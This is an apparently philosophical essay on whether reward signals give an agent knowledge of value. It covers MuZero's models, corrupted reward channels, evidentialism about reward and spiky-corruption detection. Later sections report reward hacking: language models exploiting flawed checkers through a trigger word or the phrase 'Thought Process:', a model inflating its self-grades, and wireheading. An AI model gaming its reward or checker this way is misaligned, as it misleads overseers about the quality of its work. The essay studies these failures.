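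The predictions were very accurate for the next step or so but got worse for longer sequences, even when the agent chose the actions in its usual way. They were also worse for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better way of playing that the same agent later learned. If a model's predictions don't show that a better way of playing is better, planning with that model is unlikely to find it.

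He and colleagues tested this by removing the learned habits that MuZero normally uses to decide which moves to examine first. When the search treated all moves alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft game and in Breakout. In the pole game it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the game's real rules. When they restored the habits' guidance, planning did better than the habits alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but not in Breakout. The habits apparently help by keeping the search among moves for which the model is accurate.

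A commuter who has only driven one route might be in a similar position. If a bridge closes, she may have no idea which side street to try, even though she can say how long the drive will take from any point on her usual route. A passenger might think from her estimates that she knows the town.

These findings are consistent with MuZero's success at Go, because its search there had the usual guidance. He and colleagues did not test Go, and MuZero trained far more extensively on it, so its Go model may be better than the models they examined. They also measured only how well the models predicted reward. A model could represent the position of the ball in Breakout quite well and still misjudge how many points an odd sequence of moves would bring.

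The results show that a program's model can fall well short of value equivalence, the ideal of giving the right value for every policy. MuZero's training moves its model towards this ideal only for the situations the program encounters and the actions it tries, and He and colleagues found that the model was not fully accurate even for those.

Reward may not cause all of this. Keller and colleagues found a related problem in models that had learned from observations. In Craftax, a moderate amount of practice inside the model improved a controller's first attempts at the real game. Ten times as much practice brought no further improvement and made the controller worse at learning from the game afterwards. They suggest that the model may have been accurate about familiar situations but poor about those needed for further progress, so the controller relied too heavily on what the model got right.

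He and colleagues expect that a model trained to reconstruct its observations might cope better with unfamiliar actions when data are scarce, because it can learn more from each observation than from a reward. Keller and colleagues found that reconstruction generally worked best when their programs relied on vision, but they did not test a model like MuZero's, since the alternatives they tried also learned from observations. A direct test would train both kinds of model on the same record of play and then change which outcomes earn a reward.

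## Whether a signal that can mislead still gives knowledge

MuZero's models predict reward well in the situations the program usually encounters and badly in others. Such predictions might be limited knowledge, or they might be only a habit that works. Rewards themselves can also mislead. Unhealthy food can taste good, for example, so an agent that learns perfectly from its rewards can still form a false idea of what is good for it.

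### Accuracy without foresight

Sutton and other researchers hold that an agent's knowledge consists of predictions about its own experience, such as a value function's predictions of reward. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) ask which of these predictions count as knowledge. They start from the view that knowledge requires belief, truth and justification. They don't try to settle what belief requires, but they give blindsight as an example of its absence. People with blindsight do better than chance on some visual tasks without believing that their answers are accurate.

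On their account, a prediction is true to the extent that it matches what the agent goes on to observe. They argue that reliability, the obvious test of justification, isn't enough, partly because it depends on which situations we count. Henry can reliably recognize barns by sight across the country as a whole, but not in the district with the fake fronts, and nothing in the world determines which area is the right one to use.

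Their other reason comes from a robotic arm. Two programs predicted the angle of its elbow over roughly the next two and a half seconds. One program's estimate rose before the angle did, while the other's only followed the current angle but had a lower average error.

The same thing could happen with the tide. Suppose it turns every six hours, and two mussels predict each minute whether opening will feel good. The first always expects the next feeling to be like the last, so it is wrong for one minute in every 360. The second has learned the rhythm but expects each turn ten minutes early, so it is wrong for ten minutes in every 360. The first mussel makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it never expects the tide to turn.

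Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, show that an agent can go wrong when it builds on a prediction of the first kind. In the game Minecraft, a program moved around a walled pen and learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version used a hundred pixels from its visual input, while the other had only a constant input and could do little more than repeat whether it had just touched something. By a standard measure, the second version had less error. But when the program used that version's estimates to learn what it would touch if it turned left, it predicted a wall on its left even while turning away from the wall.

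A reliabilist can accept that these examples count against average error as a measure of reliability. The relevant measure for the touch prediction is how often it is right *before* the program touches the wall, and the second version does badly on that measure. But the program's designers chose that measure because they knew what the prediction was for. The agent would need some way of choosing it for itself.

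Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at how the program learns. Their program adjusts how quickly it changes the weight it gives to each input. The weight of a relevant input should become large and then stop changing much. A measure based on this pattern distinguished the good touch prediction from the bad one when error did not. A program could calculate this measure from its own workings, so the measure is closer to a reason that the agent itself has. But it would not reveal a faulty touch sensor if the fault was regular enough for the program to learn to predict it.

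Having reasons matters most when a reliable source stops being reliable. Suppose two drivers always avoid the same road. One has been stuck there so often that she now turns off without thinking, while the other remembers that the road floods in winter. Both have been avoiding delays equally well. If they hear that the council has repaired the drains, the second driver can see at once that her reason for avoiding the road has gone, but the first may go on turning off for months. Many reliabilists accept that evidence against a source can remove a belief's justification, but an agent can respond to such evidence only if it can connect it with what it has learned. A network that changed its weights after each reward but kept no record of why would be like the first driver.

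### When the observed reward is not the true one

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose rewards can be false. Each state of the environment has a *true reward*, which is how good the state really is, and an *observed reward*, which is what the agent receives there. The corruption function determines the observed reward from the true one, and it can differ from state to state. The agent always sees which state it is in. Its goal is to collect as much true reward as possible, but it cannot see the true reward.

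In a boat-racing game, a program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It earned many points but lost every race. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

They prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can learn which rewards are true:

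1. Take any environment in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. Construct a mirror environment in which every true reward is reversed, so that a state worth 0.9 is now worth 0.1. Choose its corruption function so that every observed reward stays the same.
2. The agent receives the same observations in both environments, so it behaves in the same way in both.
3. Whatever it earns on average in one environment, it earns 1 minus that amount in the other. If it does well in one, it does equally badly in the other.

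An agent that doesn't know its environment can therefore lose, in the worst case, at least half as much as the worst possible agent could. The robot might distrust the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the shower reward is accurate and the cake reward is false.

The mirror environments differ only in what is good. Actions have the same effects in both, so the robot can still learn its way around the house and predict every reward it will observe. The theorem therefore threatens an agent's knowledge of value much more than its knowledge of other facts. If a fault reversed all the mussel's feelings, they would still change with the tide and carry as much information about it as before, but a mussel that did whatever felt best would open its shell on dry rock.

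An agent can learn the true rewards if it has more information or can safely assume more. Suppose that the robot visits only two rooms, that each is worth either 0 or 1, and that it observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The table, adapted from an example by Everitt and colleagues, lists the true rewards that remain possible:

| What the robot has to go on | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
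|---|---|
| The two observed rewards only | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| It also knows that at most one room corrupts what it observes | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| In each room it also observes a value for the other room, and all the observations agree | (0, 1) |

In the second row, the robot can rule out only that both observations are false. In the third, it observes from both the kitchen and the shower that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either value were false, both rooms would have to be corrupting its observations. The robot knows that at most one does, so it can conclude that both values are true.

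More generally, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a place it knows to be safe, or by majority vote if it can observe it from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. For example, five places are enough if two could be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so its observations in other states cannot show that the reward it observed was too high.

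### Reward as evidence of value

In most reinforcement learning, reward has two jobs. It teaches the agent, and it is also what the agent tries to maximise. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people these jobs belong to different things. Simple innate signals, such as those that food or injury produces, do the teaching. What the mind tries to maximise is a hidden quantity that he calls *basic value*, and the signals are only evidence of it. (His view is separate from evidentialism about justification, though the two fit together well.)

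He is trying to avoid two difficulties. If people pursued the signals themselves, science and love would be only ways of getting them. If reward were instead the achievement of goals people had acquired, such as proving a theorem, it would be unclear what had guided them in acquiring those goals.

De Font-Reaulx compares reward with the perception of distance. The visual system uses light from a tree to estimate how far away the tree is, and the estimate is about the tree's distance, not the light on the retina. In the same way, he thinks, a sweet taste raises the mind's estimate of a food's value, but the estimate isn't about the taste. The comparison suggests that the mussel's internal states might be about how good it is to open, rather than about the tide or coming pleasure.

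If reward is evidence, an agent can discount it. The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, then feels disgusted when he learns that they are ant larvae. On reflection, he decides that the thought of eating any insect would disgust him, so his disgust is weak evidence about whether escamoles are worth eating. He could discount the disgust only because he knew about insects and about his own reactions to them, and he did not learn all of that from feeling disgusted.

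De Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent doesn't have to reason in this way to learn basic value. An ordinary learning rule is enough if the signal is *right on average* in every situation, at least when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each one. Suppose a meal is worth 5 and eating it four times produces signals of 3, 7, 4 and 6. Each signal is wrong, but they average 5, and over many meals the agent's estimate will settle near that value.

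If sugar adds 3 to every signal, the estimate will settle near 8, and eating more meals will only make the error more stable. De Font-Reaulx describes this kind of failure when he imagines an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. The agent can't tell from steady signals around 8 whether it has a better meal or a sweeter one.

He leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of value accurate. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But then Kurt couldn't know that a shrine is holy, however well he had learned from his signals, because it wouldn't be true. A signal also can't be right on average unless there is something for it to be right about. If Carruthers is correct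 that valence represents adaptive value, the signal can be right about that biological quantity. Otherwise, an evidentialist about reward has explained how people form estimates of value without showing that any of them are knowledge.

Everitt and colleagues had already found that treating reward as evidence does not solve the problem of corruption. They considered an agent that cares only about true reward and uses Bayes's rule to work out which states are probably good. Even if it knows that no more than two states are corrupt and that many states are good, in the worst case it does as badly as an agent that simply pursues observed reward, which is nearly as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best on the evidence, but the same evidence could have come from an environment in which that state is the worst.

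This result concerns the worst case. If corruption is rare and the agent assumes so, it will usually choose a good state, and a reliabilist might credit it with knowing that the state is good. Still, an agent that stops pursuing the signal for its own sake changes what it wants without gaining a new way to detect when the signal is false.

### Errors that attract the learner

Sight misleads people too. A straight stick looks bent in water, and a hot road can look wet. If occasional errors ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything by looking. So the errors in evaluative signals would rule out knowledge only if they were worse in some way than the errors of sight.

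Random errors do little harm. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learn from a faulty checker, which accepts or rejects each answer. In their mathematical model, learning depends on how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the language model learns more slowly than it would from a perfect checker but ends up just as accurate. If the checker accepts both equally often, the language model learns nothing, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the language model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write computer programs.

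Their calculation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted. In practice, a learner may find a particular kind of wrong answer that the checker nearly always accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the learner can trigger may stop or reverse it. In one experiment it describes, the checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The trained model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another case, the judge was a language model that could be misled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and about 94% of the trained model's answers became just the words "Thought Process:".

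A simulation by Everitt and colleagues shows why this matters for knowledge. It used a grid of 25 squares. On one square the agent observed a reward of 1, although the true reward was 0. Four other squares gave a true reward of 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. The observed reward was accurate on all 24 of these squares, but a standard learner spent nearly all its time on the inaccurate one. Its observed reward averaged 0.92, while its true reward averaged about 0.01.

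A reward signal can thus be reliable across an environment and still be wrong nearly all the time about the place where the agent ends up. Sight is usually different, because people don't gather where illusions occur. A traveller in the desert might walk towards a mirage, but she moves on when she finds no water. The learner on the corrupt square has no reason to leave, because it keeps receiving the reward that brought it there.

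Everitt and colleagues also tested an agent that explored the grid and then chose at random among the squares with high observed rewards. Its true reward averaged about 0.77, far more than the standard learner's. The agent had not identified the corrupt square, and did better only because it relied less on the highest reward it had observed.

### Agents that stimulate their own reward

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. The rats did so compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this behavior with people's use of pleasurable drugs.

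*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that an agent that wants only observed reward should behave like the rats if it can. If pressing a lever always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most 0.8 per step, then each step of work gives the agent at least 0.2 less than the lever would. Later rewards can't make up the difference, because the lever already gives the maximum at every later step. So the agent should always press the lever, however much it cares about the future.

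They then trained two language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on tasks that included writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. The models also graded their own work from 0 to 1. When one model's grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but a separate measure of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. When that separate measure was the reward, it reached about 0.20. When the grades didn't affect the reward, models still overrated their summaries, but by much less. The other model also overrated itself, but still got 75% of its simple sums right.

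The first model's high grades may reflect false beliefs about its summaries, or the model may only have learned to write a high number. The rats' behavior is similarly ambiguous. A rat might press the lever because it mistakes the current for a sign of something good, such as food, or it might know that no food is coming and want the feeling anyway. If a hungry rat pressed the lever and then looked for food, that would be evidence of a mistake.

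In the second case, the rat knows where the lever is and what pressing it does, and learning more about its surroundings would give it no reason to stop. It would stop only if it wanted something besides the feeling. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this point about machines. An agent that wants the world to be a certain way, and uses its signals to find out whether it is, gains nothing by producing the signals itself, just as a woman who wants her house to be warm gains nothing by holding a match under the thermometer.

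De Font-Reaulx therefore thinks that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not stimulate its own reward, because doing so would create misleading evidence about what it was trying to achieve. He compares such a reward to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source. But a rat that knows nothing about electrodes could not know the source of its reward. People can also know the source and still keep seeking the reward. Someone who scrolls through her phone for hours while thinking it a waste of time probably isn't misled about the value of scrolling, but fails to act on what she knows.

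Self-stimulation can also destroy knowledge an agent already has. If the mussel could hold its pleasure at the maximum, its feelings would no longer change with the tide, and it would have no other way to learn that the tide had turned. A rat that presses its lever all day still has another source of knowledge, because it can see its cage.

### Checking one source against another

Someone who suspects that a stick in water only looks bent can run her hand along it. The check is useful because water bends light but does not affect touch, so the same fault is unlikely to mislead both senses. People can check pain in the same way. A man whose back aches can have a doctor look for an injury, and may learn that there isn't one.

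Everitt and colleagues observe that people learn what is valuable by feeling pleasure and pain, watching what others do, listening to stories, and hearing their parents judge various situations. A child who loves sweets can learn from a story that too many will rot her teeth, long before she has a toothache. But most of these sources depend on sight, hearing and language. When the child checks her pleasure against a story, evaluation is no longer her only input or the only ground for her belief.

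Adding sources helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same errors. A majority vote among such judges could easily be wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that no amount of checking can rule out that all the sources are wrong in ways that agree, but this is the general sceptic's doubt and also applies to sight and hearing.

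### Whether one stream can check itself

An agent with only one evaluative signal can still compare what it receives at different times and places. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that such comparisons can reveal false rewards if true rewards change gradually from place to place and false ones stand out. In one of the paper's grids, true rewards rise by at most 1 with each step, up to 10 at the goal. Two corners seem to offer 11, although the squares next to them offer only 6 or 7. An ordinary learner went straight to a corner and collected a true reward of 48 on average. A learner that treated such jumps as suspect, and replaced the suspect rewards with cautious estimates from the surrounding squares, collected 64, the best possible score. It needed nearly twice as much practice as a learner that received the true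 rewards.

The second learner could see which square it was on, and the researchers told it how much rewards could differ between squares a given distance apart. The limpet could use its count of steps in a similar way, and the mussel could use time. If the mussel's feelings normally change only as the tide does, a moment of intense pleasure in the middle of a long bad spell might be a fault in its nerves or a real splash of food. The mussel would be right to distrust the feeling only if it had reason to expect good things to come and go slowly, and that expectation would have to come from its past feelings or from what it started with.

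Later feelings can also correct earlier ones. If a food tastes good but makes an agent sick an hour later, an agent that adds up its rewards over the whole hour will learn to value the food less. This could partly correct the sugar signal, but it would not help if the damage never hurts, or hurts too late for the agent to connect it with what it ate.

A steady error is the hardest to detect. Suppose a parasite slowly poisons the mussel whenever it opens, and also makes opening feel slightly better than it should. If the poison never affects how the mussel feels, its feelings will be just as consistent as those of a healthy mussel in richer water.
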